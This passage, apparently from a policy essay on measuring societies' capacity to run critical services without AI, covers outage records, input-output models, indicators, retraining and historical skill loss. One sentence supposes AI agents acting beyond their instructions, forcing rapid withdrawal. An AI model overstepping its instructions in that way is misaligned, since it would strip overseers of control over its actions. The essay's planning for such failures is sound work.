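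Other features of these cases make dependence look worse than it is. An outage or attack comes without warning, whereas a government that withdrew AI deliberately could give the benefits office six months to print manuals and train people. A cyberattack also tends to take away databases, email and telephones, which staff would keep in a planned withdrawal. Some AI outages also disrupt other services. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026).

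Suppose officers settle 100 claims on a day when both the AI and the case system are down, but could settle 480 if only the AI were down. An auditor who took 100 as the office's capacity without AI would understate it almost fivefold. We have no reason to expect overestimates and underestimates to cancel out, so the office needs to know exactly what it lost each time.

### What to record in the next outage

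The benefits office will probably have an AI outage before it has organised a full exercise. If it keeps a good record, it can learn some of the same things at almost no extra risk to claimants. It should write down:

- when the AI's answers began to get worse, when staff noticed, when it stopped, when it came back, and when the office cleared the backlog;
- which systems failed and which still worked, including other AI tools;
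- what each officer used instead, such as paper, older software, another company's model or a chatbot on a personal phone;
- how many urgent and ordinary claims the office settled each hour, and how many it postponed;
- how many officers worked on claims, how many of them had recent unaided practice, and how much overtime or outside help they needed;
- how many decisions were wrong, based on a random sample that a reviewer checks later;
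- which claimants suffered harm, such as missing a rent payment, and whether the delay caused it.

The third item is the easiest to leave out. Suppose the office settles 900 claims during a one-day outage, but officers use another chatbot for 500 of them. People working without AI settled only 400, though that number might have been slightly higher if the chatbot users had worked unaided too. Short diaries could help record this use of other chatbots. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* used diaries to study knowledge workers during four days without language models, followed by interviews.

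The office also needs the same hourly figures from several ordinary weeks beforehand and from another office that kept its AI. It can't reconstruct them later if nobody collected them. A regulator could make the comparison much easier by requiring every office to use the same form and by publishing the suppliers' outage times.

Someone should be responsible for the record from the first minute, because the people best placed to fill it in will be busy with claimants. That person should have a printed copy of the form. The last entries will come weeks later, since a claimant whose payment was three days late may not know until the end of the month whether the landlord will accept the rent.

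## Combining the results into a picture of a whole society

A country whose benefits offices, banks and hospitals have each passed an AI-off exercise could still fail badly if it lost AI everywhere at once, because each organisation passed while those around it still had their AI.

### Why separate passes don't add up

Several plans may count on the same people, as the ten banks did with one agency's investigators. Suppose a benefits office, a tax office and a city council each plan to call back retired officials from lists of 100, 80 and 60 names, or 240 in all. If the lists contain only 150 different people, the three plans are 90 people short. The armed forces may want some of them too. In its guidance on working with private companies, NATO (2026) asks governments to settle competing civil and military claims on personnel, and mentions reservists who work for both. Merging the lists would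 take little work, but no organisation can do it alone because none has the others' lists.

Services that share AI suppliers may lose their AI at the same time. In an ordinary drill, a hospital that falls behind can send patients to the next town, but it can't do that if the hospitals there have lost their AI too.

Services also depend on each other. The benefits office might settle all 3,000 urgent claims by hand, but the claimants would still have no money for food if their banks couldn't process the payments. FedScoop's cybersecurity commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) makes the similar point that a completed assessment can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together.

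Even without any of these links, good results for each service can leave a low chance that all of them would cope without AI. If ten services each have an independent 90% chance of coping, the chance that all ten cope is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### How one service's loss spreads

Engineers have a simple model of how a failure in one sector spreads to others. Haimes and Jiang (2001) introduced it in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapting the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, which describes how industries use each other's products. Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005) set out the theory more fully in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*.

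The model measures each sector's *inoperability*, the share of its normal output that it can't deliver. Zero means that the sector is working normally, and one means that it has stopped. The equation is

$$x = Ax + c$$

Here *c* lists each sector's direct losses, *x* lists the total losses, and *A* is a table showing how much of each sector's loss passes to every other sector.

Suppose that losing AI directly costs a country's power companies 50% of their output. Its telephone companies hardly use AI and lose nothing directly. But phone masts need electricity, so 30% of the power companies' loss passes to the telephone companies. Power crews need phones to coordinate repairs, so 40% of the telephone companies' loss passes back. If *p* is the total loss in power and *t* is the total loss in telephones, then

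$$p = 0.4t + 0.5 \qquad t = 0.3p$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives *p* = 0.12*p* + 0.5, so *p* = 0.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 57%. The telephone companies lose 30% of that, or about 17%.

The same answer comes from following the damage in rounds. The power companies lose 50%, which costs the telephone companies 15%. That costs the power companies another 6%, which costs the telephone companies another 1.8%, and so on until the additions are too small to matter. For any number of sectors, the total is

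$$x = (I - A)^{-1}c$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. This works as long as the rounds die away, a condition that *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) expresses by saying that *A* must be stable.

An auditor who examined only the telephone companies would report that they could operate normally without AI, and would miss a 17% loss.

The model also shows why it matters whether sectors lose AI together. Suppose the telephone companies did use AI, and losing it cut their output by 20% directly. Tested separately, the two sectors would report losses of 50% and 20%. If both lost AI at once, their total losses would be about 66% and 40%.

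### What the model leaves out

Effects in the model are proportional, so doubling the direct loss doubles the total, but real services often have thresholds. A hospital with 60% of its normal electricity might keep all its urgent work going by turning off the heating in its offices, while one with 20% might have to close. The model can also give impossible results when losses are severe. If power and telephones each lost 90% directly, it would put the power companies' total loss at 143%.

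People also adapt. A power company might give its crews radios, which would reduce the 40% that passes back from the telephone companies. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) explains that computable general equilibrium models, another family of economic models, can include substitution and effects that aren't proportional.

Finding the numbers in *A* is another problem. The data behind Leontief's model record what industries buy from each other, but a cheap input can be vital, as Ford found with its parts. The benefits office's sorting software could well be another example. Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues do see an advantage in these data, which is that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes them.

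The basic equation also leaves out time. The 2005 paper describes a version that follows recovery over time, which would be more useful for a reversal. Neither version would show that two sectors were counting on the same 90 retired officials, unless somebody added a limit on staff. Researchers have begun to apply the method to people as well as equipment. *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Hurricane Impact on Regional Workforce Productivity* uses it to study the loss of workers after a storm.

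More detailed models exist, but FFI, Norway's defence research institute, notes that they need much more computing power and large amounts of data that are hard to get. A government could reasonably start with the simple model and rough estimates from the services. The results would be good enough to suggest which services should hold a joint exercise first, but too crude to predict how much electricity the country would lose.

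### One score for five services

A minister will probably want one number for the whole country. Suppose a country has five critical services, and each must keep at least half its normal output to avoid serious harm. Without AI, four could each deliver 90% of normal output, and the fifth could deliver 10%.

| Method | Result | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoreboard of every service | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Very little with five services, but a lot with 200 |
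| Average | 0.74 | One service has almost collapsed |
| Weakest service | 0.1 | How the other four are doing |

If the fifth service were payments, people in that country would struggle to buy food, even though the average of 0.74 is well above 0.5 and a minister could announce that the country had passed. Weighting the services by size or spending might not help, because a small service can be one that everybody needs.

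An average also rewards repairs to the services that need them least. The country could raise its score to 0.82 by improving the four good services from 0.9 to 1.0, without improving the fifth.

The weakest-service score always reflects the failing service, but it hardly responds to changes in the others. If the other four services fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the score would still be 0.1, even though the country would have gone from one failing service to five.

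The best choice is probably a scoreboard that lists each service's result next to its minimum, with a headline such as "one of five critical services would fall below its minimum". It has to show the minimums because they differ between services. The benefits office needs to process only 3,000 of its 10,000 daily claims, so it would pass with a result of 0.4, but heart monitoring could fail with 0.9.

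The four scores of 0.9 may be too high if those services were tested while payments were working normally. A tester could run the scores through the inoperability model before adding them to the scoreboard, and mark them as estimates until they are checked in a joint exercise.

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a pilot of a Cyber Resilience Index for Britain's critical infrastructure. If the index turns out to be an average, it could hide one very weak sector in the same way.

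### What losing satellite navigation would cost

Economy-wide estimates already exist for the loss of a different technology, satellite navigation, in Britain. It guides drivers, ships and ambulances, and supplies precise time to other systems. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, put the cost of losing it at £1,424 million for 24 hours and £7,644 million for seven days.

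Each sector's share of the loss depends heavily on its fallback. Stock exchanges and high-frequency traders have clocks that stay accurate without the satellites, so the estimated loss in finance over seven days is zero. Ports would lose £1,309 million because their automatic cranes would stop and have no fallback.

Repeating the exercise made it more useful. A 2017 study had estimated a loss of £5,153.5 million over five days, and Flytkjær and Sabri worked out why the later estimate was higher. Part of the increase came from assuming a longer outage. Wider use of satellite navigation raised the estimate by about £1,174 million, and better backups reduced it by about £1,171 million. A government that repeated this kind of estimate for AI every few years could see whether its fallbacks were keeping up with its use of AI.

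The study also shows why a government shouldn't estimate the cost of losing AI from the money that AI saves. Satellite navigation brings Britain benefits of £13,622 million a year, or about £262 million a week. Losing it for a week would cost about 29 times as much. (The two figures don't cover exactly the same uses, but the ratio is still about 24 without ports, which have no benefit figure.) The gap is widest for the systems that track emergency vehicles and crews. These systems bring benefits of £110 million a year, but losing them for a week would cost £1,969 million.

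Much of the gap probably comes from using different comparisons. The benefits are relative to a Britain that never came to rely on satellite navigation, whereas the losses are what today's Britain would suffer in an outage, when drivers would have little time to find a paper map and learn to use it. AI may well be similar. A benefits office that saves £2 million a year by using AI could lose far more than that in a bad month without it.

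The study relied on economic modelling and interviews with more than 20 experts rather than an actual satellite shutdown. It assumed that most sectors judged in 2017 to be able to withstand a five-day outage could also withstand a seven-day one, but an exercise might have shown otherwise.

### Requirements without numbers

NATO has had a list of requirements for whole countries since 2016. Its members are supposed to have:

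- continuity of government and critical government services
- resilient energy supplies
- the ability to deal with uncontrolled movements of people
- resilient food and water resources
- the ability to deal with mass casualties and health crises
- resilient communications
- resilient transport

The list would be a good starting point for choosing which services to test without AI, though it leaves out banking. It is much less useful for setting a pass mark, because the published requirements include no numbers. "Resilient energy supplies" is vague, whereas Britain's electricity standard requires 60% of demand to be restored within 24 hours.

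Members also assess themselves. NATO says they can measure their own preparedness against the requirements, and Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute, notes that NATO policy treats resilience as primarily a national responsibility. Members must still report on their preparedness in each round of NATO's defence planning, but according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, some have treated the requirements more like ambitions.

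Kovalčíková and Spatafora (2026), in *Not just an addendum*, found that the European Union also has trouble comparing its members' risk assessments because there are no common reporting standards. They also describe how hard it is to measure resilience itself. Spending is easier to count, but it would be a poor substitute for a test. In 2025 NATO members pledged up to 1.5% of national income for a group of purposes that includes resilience, but a country could spend that much on ports and data centres without training anyone to work without AI.

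### A national exercise

Estonia has come closer than most countries to testing everybody at once. Estonian law requires a nationwide crisis exercise at least every four years. The main phase of the latest, LYNX 2026 (ILVES in Estonian), ran from 8 to 12 June. Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*, reports that nearly 4,000 people, about 1,000 more than expected, took part from more than 150 organisations. Participants included the president, parliament, the government and local authorities. Moldovan observers counted around 70 training sessions and 40 smaller exercises within LYNX, according to CNMC's *Strengthening national resilience*.

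The Government Office of Estonia's *The LYNX 2026 (ILVES 2026)* describes an exercise in which participants practised keeping electricity, communications, food and fuel going. Working without AI is not among the stated aims, but an exercise of this size would be a very good place to add it. On the third day, the organisers could declare that all AI had stopped and ask each organisation to name the people it would call in. By that evening, they would know how many people had been named by more than one organisation.

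The exercise would still provide little evidence of skill unless some of those people did real work. A sensible design might combine a discussion among all 150 organisations with a live or simulated AI-off test in ten of them, chosen at random.

### Counting former workers

If a country gave up AI permanently, it would need to rehire people who used to do the work AI now does. Labour statistics can show roughly how many of them there are and how quickly that number is changing.

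Call centres are a good example because they adopted AI early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, found that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

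The 5.3% drop in jobs may understate the loss of human capacity, because it doesn't measure skill. If the remaining workers now read out answers that AI has written, the number who could answer a difficult call by themselves may have fallen much further. On the other hand, somebody who left last year still knows how to do the job and could be part of the reserve.

Revelio Labs found that half of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to a new job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Many still deal with customers, and some might return to call centres for a better wage. Another 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher, so they would presumably be harder to attract back.

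A global total can also mislead a national government. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that outsourcing firms in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and were still growing. A British bank that replaces a call centre in Manila with AI may have no former call-centre workers in Britain. Its reserve of people who know the work is in the Philippines, where other employers will be competing for them.

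Estimating the reserve from such figures requires knowing how long ago people left. Suppose a country has let 1,000 benefits officers go in each of the past five years. Suppose also that, after a short refresher, 80% of those who left in the past year could still do the work, and that this share falls by 20 percentage points for each earlier year.

$$1{,}000 \times (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0) = 2{,}000$$

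If one in four of those would agree to return, the country has 500 officers in reserve, whereas a simple count of leavers would give 5,000. Both sets of percentages are invented. A government could replace them with real ones by each year inviting a few hundred former officers to take a paid test and recording how many accept.

Job advertisements could provide further evidence. Some financial authorities already analyse them to follow the spread of AI, according to the Financial Stability Board. These authorities could also look in the advertisements for signs that employers have stopped hiring beginners for work that AI now does.

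### Six national indicators

A government could start with a short list and use mostly data that somebody already collects or could collect cheaply.

| Indicator | Source | How often | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its minimum that each critical service could deliver without AI, in the first week and the third month | Staff audits and AI-off exercises | Every year | The third-month figure is a projection |
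| Reserve staff who appear in more than one plan | Merged staff and contact lists | Twice a year | Some people on the lists won't come |
| Services whose AI and fallback share a supplier, cloud or other common dependency | Supplier registers, with spot checks | Every year | Hidden AI won't appear |
| Former workers, by occupation and years since they left | Tax records and labour surveys | Every quarter | Job titles don't show who can still do the work |
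| Beginners who have passed an unaided test of the work | Employers and training colleges | Every year | Trainees may cram for the test |
| Services that stay above their minimum when all lose AI at once | A national exercise | Every two to four years | Too rare to show gradual change |

The list of duplicated reserve staff is the easiest place to begin because it needs no exercise. A small team could probably produce a first version for one city in a few weeks. The yearly figure for each service is the most valuable and by far the most expensive, so the government should produce it first for the services with the shortest time to survive.

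Inspectors can also check the indicators against each other. If a hospital group reports that it could deliver 90% of its minimum without AI, but the number of beginners passing the unaided test has fallen to zero, an inspector should find out who would do the work. A rising number of former workers needs a similar check, because it means a larger reserve for a few years but fewer current staff in the services.

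### Who should collect the results

An AI supplier may want the results to show that customers could leave easily, to avoid being regulated as a critical supplier, or that they couldn't, to justify a higher price. Suppliers therefore shouldn't choose the tests or calculate the scores, but they should have to hand over facts that only they know, such as the times of outages and which services use which model.

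Service operators also have a conflict of interest, and they may lack a reason to pay for a good fallback. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that firms' financial incentives to buy resilient precise time signals weren't enough to prevent the wider economic harm from a disruption. Similarly, a bank that cuts its payment investigators keeps the savings, while shops and benefits claimants bear much of the harm if payments stop.

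The work could be divided among several bodies. Sector regulators should oversee the exercises because they know how each service works. A national statistics office should produce the figures on former workers, because it has the records and is used to protecting them. One small body should merge the results and look for staff who have been counted more than once and suppliers that several sectors share. It should report to parliament as well as to ministers, because ministers may not welcome a bad result shortly before an election. It should also be able to compile its own figures without AI.

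Britain has some of the institutions needed for this. The Cabinet Office runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines how prepared the government is for worst-case scenarios across 23 types of response. In 2026 it set up a team to challenge the assessment for the first time, and it plans panels of outside experts to examine preparations for the gravest crises. The government could add running critical services without AI to the assessment if it isn't already included.

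### When results carry penalties

Once managers can lose a bonus or a licence over a bad score, they will have a reason to improve the score even if doing so makes nobody safer. A benefits office could lower its minimum from 3,000 urgent claims to 1,000 by tightening its definition of "urgent". A bank could relabel its fraud model as ordinary software and leave it running during the test. A hospital could keep 200 retired nurses on its reserve list without phoning any of them.

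Inspectors can make this harder by setting the minimum themselves, choosing the day of the test and phoning a random sample of the reserve list. Punishing concealment more severely than failure would also help. For example, an office that reports 16% of its minimum and has a plan to reach 40% should get time and money, while one that reports 90% and turns out to have 16% should face a penalty.

A service can't stay at 16% for ever without consequences, though, or managers will learn that they can ignore the results. One compromise is to attach no penalty to the first result but enforce the repair deadline that the service and its regulator agree afterwards.

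### Publishing results without exposing weak points

A full scoreboard would help voters and other services that need to plan, but it would also help an attacker. If it showed that one region's ambulance service could deliver only 10% of its minimum without AI, a hostile state would know which supplier to attack.

Governments often respond by publishing very little. The Financial Stability Board found that just over half of the financial supervisors that collect data on AI publish combined results, and the others publish nothing. Kovalčíková and Spatafora report that EU countries worry about sharing their national risk assessments even with one another. This secrecy protects weak services from attackers, but it also shields managers of those services from criticism. A hospital also can't prepare for the ambulance service's 10% if it doesn't know about it.

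The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks and publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register. The results for AI could be split the same way. The public version could give the number of services below their minimum in each sector, their average shortfall, and whether the number has risen since last year. The name and score of each weak service would go in confidence to the services that depend on it and to a parliamentary committee.

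Withholding operators' names won't work everywhere. If a country has only two payment systems, an attacker learns nearly as much from a report that one of them would fail as from its name. In such cases, the government could delay publication until the operator has fixed the problem, but the delay needs a limit, perhaps a year. Otherwise, an operator could keep its result secret by never fixing the problem.

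Reports on exercises can be late even when nobody is hiding anything. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls on the four UK governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. Britain has since held its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, which involved thousands of people. Early findings were available in time for the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* in March 2026, but the full report isn't due until this winter. A year-old report on pandemic planning may still be mostly right, but a report on an AI-off exercise could be out of date by then, because the service could have replaced its models and lost many of its practised staff.

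## Estimating when going back stops being feasible

Going back to working without AI stops being feasible when rebuilding a service would take longer than the public can wait for it. The benefits office's claimants can wait 14 days. If the office needed two years to train enough people to settle 3,000 urgent claims a day, it could not cope with losing its AI tomorrow.

A government that chose to withdraw AI could give notice, though, and leave the AI running while people trained. If *R* is the time to recover, *S* is the time to survive and *N* is the length of notice, the office can go back when

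$$R \le N + S$$

The office would pass with two years' notice. How much notice a government can give depends on why it wants to remove the AI. If the AI has slowly become less accurate, the office could probably keep using it for two years with extra checks. If AI agents are acting beyond their instructions, ministers may have only hours. It makes sense to work out *R* first and then ask which emergencies would leave that much time.

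### Too slow, too expensive or too unpopular

An official who says "we can't go back" may mean several things. Going back is technically infeasible if no amount of money would get it done in time, for instance because nobody is left who can teach the work.

Going back is financially infeasible if the only obstacle is that the country couldn't pay for it. The benefits office employs 60 people and would need 150 officers to work without AI, so it would have to hire 90 more. At £40,000 each, they would cost £3.6 million a year, which ministers could find for one office. If 1,000 similar services had to do the same, the country would need 90,000 recruits and £3.6 billion a year.

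Going back is politically infeasible if the people and the money exist but no government could make the decision and stick to it. Claimants who are used to an answer in minutes might have to wait a week, and an opposition party could win votes by promising to turn the AI back on.

These limits can change at different speeds. Voters can change their minds within a week of a scandal, and a parliament can find money in a month, but officers take longer to gain experience. A government that considers withdrawal politically impossible today should therefore still track whether it is technically possible.

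### Training 150 officers

The benefits office has 24 practised officers. Suppose each can train two recruits a year, and each recruit can do the work and teach it by the end of that year. The number of officers then triples every year.

| Experts at the start | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | **216** | | | |
| 6 | 18 | 54 | **162** | | |
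| 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | **243** |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing 18 of the 24 experts would add one year to the rebuilding, and losing five of the remaining six would add two more. If the last expert left, the office could not rebuild from its own staff. It would have to find retired officers, borrow people from another office, or ask recruits to work out the job from old case files.

A steady fall in the number of experts can therefore look less serious than it is. Suppose three of the 24 experts leave each year and nobody replaces them. The office needs at least 17 to rebuild in two years and at least six to rebuild in three. It would lose the two-year option in the third year, the three-year option in the seventh and its last expert in the eighth. Anyone with the staff records could work out those dates today.

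The estimate depends heavily on new officers being able to teach after a year. If only the original experts could teach, 24 of them would need three years, six would need 12 years, and one would need 75. An office with only a handful of experts left should probably have them train teachers first.

Manuals help because they let each expert teach more people. If a good manual let each expert train four recruits a year instead of two, six experts could rebuild the office in two years rather than three.

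The real office might be faster than the table suggests, because its other 36 officers are out of practice rather than untrained. If a few weeks of refresher training were enough for them, the office could start with 60 officers and have 180 about a year later. But some recruits would drop out, and experts who spend half the day teaching would settle fewer claims.

### A model with a point of no return

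*The enrichment paradox*, the 2026 paper whose model takes centuries to undo a decade of delegation, tries to locate the point of no return for a whole society. In it, Park, Kim and Han follow two quantities. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

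The first term represents learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from the tasks they still do, which is why the term includes 1 − *D*. They learn faster when they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The paper sets *ε* to a small number, 0.01, so that learning can start even when *H* is zero. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at rate *β* on the tasks people delegate.

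Delegation has its own equation:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

Here *K* is the AI's capability compared with a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, and *δ*, which multiplies the average level of delegation *D̄*, sets how strongly. The danger comes from a loop in which delegating makes people less capable, so the AI looks better by comparison and they delegate more.

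Park, Kim and Han repeatedly simulated 100 people at different values of *K*. When *K* was below 0.80, human capability settled above 0.80. When *K* was 0.85, it settled at about 0.59, and at 0.90 it fell to 0.16. They put the critical threshold near 0.85, though it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the other settings.

The paper also tests a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI. At a *K* of 0.90, 20% unaided practice raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but easy to misread, because people would still have less than a third of full capability, well below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. Getting above 0.5 took 40% unaided practice.

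### Testing the model

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Park, Kim and Han estimated forgetting rates by taking one result from each of four fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, and calculating the value of *β* that would produce it. A formula with one adjustable number can always fit one data point, so the match doesn't show that the formula is right. They acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom". They don't use the Norwegian trial, in which doctors lost no skill on average.

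A larger test used 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explained about 95% of the variation in these results, but it used each country's internet adoption as its measure of delegation. Pupils who have the internet at home aren't necessarily using a machine to do their mathematics, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of the period. Scores can also fall for many other reasons, such as school closures during the pandemic.

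The threshold would be hard to use as a warning even if it were real. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023 on the paper's own measure, which compares benchmark scores with those of human experts. The threshold may also depend on where the simulations begin. Everyone in them starts with a capability of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their tasks. The model has two possible end states, so different starting values could well lead to the other one. Park, Kim and Han call the threshold a hypothesis.

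The claim about centuries has a more basic problem, which shows up when we remove the AI completely. With *D* = 0, the forgetting term disappears, and the time for capability to climb from 0 to 0.5 is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

The paper instead gives the timescale as 1/(*αε*), which is 100/*α*. That is how long it would take to reach full capability if people kept learning at their initial rate. But in the equation, learning speeds up as people gain skill. With the paper's standard *α* of 0.05, half of full capability returns after about 92 units of time, not the supplement's 2,000. Another part of the paper puts recovery at about 78 units, which is much closer to 92.

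The benefits office's training calculation uses nearly the same equation. Tripling every year corresponds to an *α* of about 1.1 a year, and 4.6 divided by 1.1 is a little over four years. In the table, the office starts with one expert and has 81 officers after four years, just over half of the 150 it needs.

A loss of skill can still last in this model if people go on delegating. With the paper's standard settings, people who have lost nearly all their capability can't regain it unless they do more than 37.5% of the work themselves. An office in that position wouldn't recover by turning its AI off one day a week, but it would recover after a full reversal, because nobody could delegate anything.

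Recovery could also take centuries if *α* were tiny. The school scores gave a value of 0.013, apparently per year, which would mean waiting about 350 years. But that figure comes from changes in scores as internet use spread. The office's recruits would be relearning a lost skill with a teacher, which nobody in the data was doing.

### Skills that countries lost and rebuilt

Real cases give a better idea of how long relearning takes. Perhaps the best known is Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, decided to make more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

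The engineers rebuilt the process from the old records, but the new Fogbank came out too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains, citing a journal from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that an impurity in the original was essential. The records didn't mention it, so the engineers couldn't have reproduced that step from them. The agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million on the problem. That included $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians wouldn't lose their skills.

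The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same audit as evidence of bad management rather than a lack of expertise. It has a point, because the agency had allowed two years to relearn the process but opened the new plant about a year late, and GAO noted that this matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. But a country with practised staff wouldn't have needed those two years. The agency eventually succeeded, and it later described the new material as being as good as the original, if not better.

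Britain had a similar experience with nuclear submarines. RAND, an American research institute, studied the Astute class for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. Almost 20 years had passed since Britain designed its previous class. The shipyard at Barrow had shrunk from more than 13,000 workers to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the industry. The first Astute was 57 months late, and by 2009 the contract was expected to cost £1.35 billion, or 53%, more than the original price.

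The gap was only one of the causes. The ministry had also handed design responsibilities to a contractor that had never designed a submarine, and new design software slowed the work. RAND concludes that Britain should have foreseen the cost of the gap and budgeted for it, but doesn't conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap.

Progress improved after 2003, when about 100 designers and managers from the American shipbuilder Electric Boat began to help. Britain has since completed six of the seven planned submarines. It could get this help only because another country had kept building submarines. If every country handed the same work to AI at about the same time, there might be no foreign experts to ask.

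The US Navy's return to navigating by the stars was cheaper but much less complete. The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998, and the Navy stopped training the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). But the Navy's own account says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. The head of Navy training told Michigan Public (2016) that crews had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time available".

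Training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, largely because of fears about cyberattacks. The Academy had kept its sextants, which measure the angles of stars. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared teaching materials.

However, the new course gave students only three hours on the subject. Ocean Navigator pointed out that it left out the core work of a celestial navigator, and a student quoted in The Daily Herald's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* thought that learning to use a sextant properly could take a year of classes. Nearly 600 students also practise on summer cruises each year and come away with a practical understanding, according to *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's announcement (Arneson, 2015). A government that counted courses would have recorded a full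 recovery in 2015, although most graduates probably couldn't have crossed an ocean by celestial navigation.

In all these cases something useful had survived, whether a pilot plant, a foreign shipyard or a rival academy. The countries also had more time than a benefits office would, because the old warheads still worked and the ships still had GPS. We hear mostly about skills that somebody decided to rebuild, so these examples probably make recovery look more likely than it is.

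Records can survive without being much use. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes how the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado documented its production of plutonium cores from 1952 to 1989, and how the records then went into a vault and people nearly forgot about them. The benefits office should make someone responsible for its manuals and have a recruit try to follow them every year.

### Which signs come first

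An office that fails a drill has already lost its ability to work without AI. Other signs appear earlier because training an expert takes years. The table ranks five of them for the benefits office. The warning times are rough guesses, and another profession would need its own.

| Sign | Warning | Why it may mislead | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges cut training places | Five years or more | Students may be avoiding low pay rather than AI | No new course starts for a year |
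| The office stops hiring beginners | Three to five years | A budget freeze may affect every job | It hires none for 12 months |
| Experts approach retirement | One to five years | Some will stay on, and others will leave early | It expects fewer than 20 practised officers within a year |
| Managers delete old procedures | Months | Officers may have a better copy | A procedure goes without a tested replacement |
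| Staff fail drills | None | One failure may be bad luck | They fail twice in a row |

The earliest signs are also the least certain. A college might close a course and reopen it two years later, doing little harm. A failed drill is much stronger evidence, but by then the office would need years to repair the damage. A sensible response is to take more drastic action as the evidence gets stronger. When a course closes, the office could pay for a few training places itself. When staff fail two drills, it should stop handing more work to AI until they pass.

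Drills can give some warning before anybody fails one. Park, Kim and Han point to research on other complex systems, which often recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach collapse. If the office's staff needed two hours to reach a safe pace in the first drill, three in the second and five in the third, managers should worry even if the staff passed each time.

The trigger is 20 officers because the office needs 17 to keep its two-year route, loses three a year, and takes a year to train a recruit. If it starts training only when it is down to 17, it will fall to 14 before the first recruits are ready.

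Mathematics may provide an early example of a warning from the top of the table. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than three quarters said AI's rapid progress was draining their motivation for research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They answered before Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof has about 17 million lines of computer-checked code that people do not yet understand.

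The survey measures intentions, and people who are worried about AI may have been keener to answer it. Bad news unrelated to AI also affects answers to such surveys. *Before the Exodus?* reports that Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in March 2025 and found that the share likely to remain in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months. The cause was a change in American science funding. The scientists also had to remember how they had felt six months earlier, and people who are upset may remember the past as better than it was.

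A fall in enrolment would be stronger evidence, but it will take longer to appear. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests it could be five to seven years away. By then, many of the people in this year's survey would have left. The survey would be worth repeating every year with the same people, to find out how many of those who say they may leave actually do.

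Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* are optimistic. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost", but he considers this unlikely. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving long after computers became better at it than people. Mathematics could survive in the same way because people enjoy it. Very few people will assess benefits claims for enjoyment, so that skill will last only as long as somebody pays for it.

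### The electricity objection

A modern city would be in serious trouble after a few weeks without electricity, yet no government trains people to run one without it. If societies can depend on electricity forever, why should they treat AI differently?

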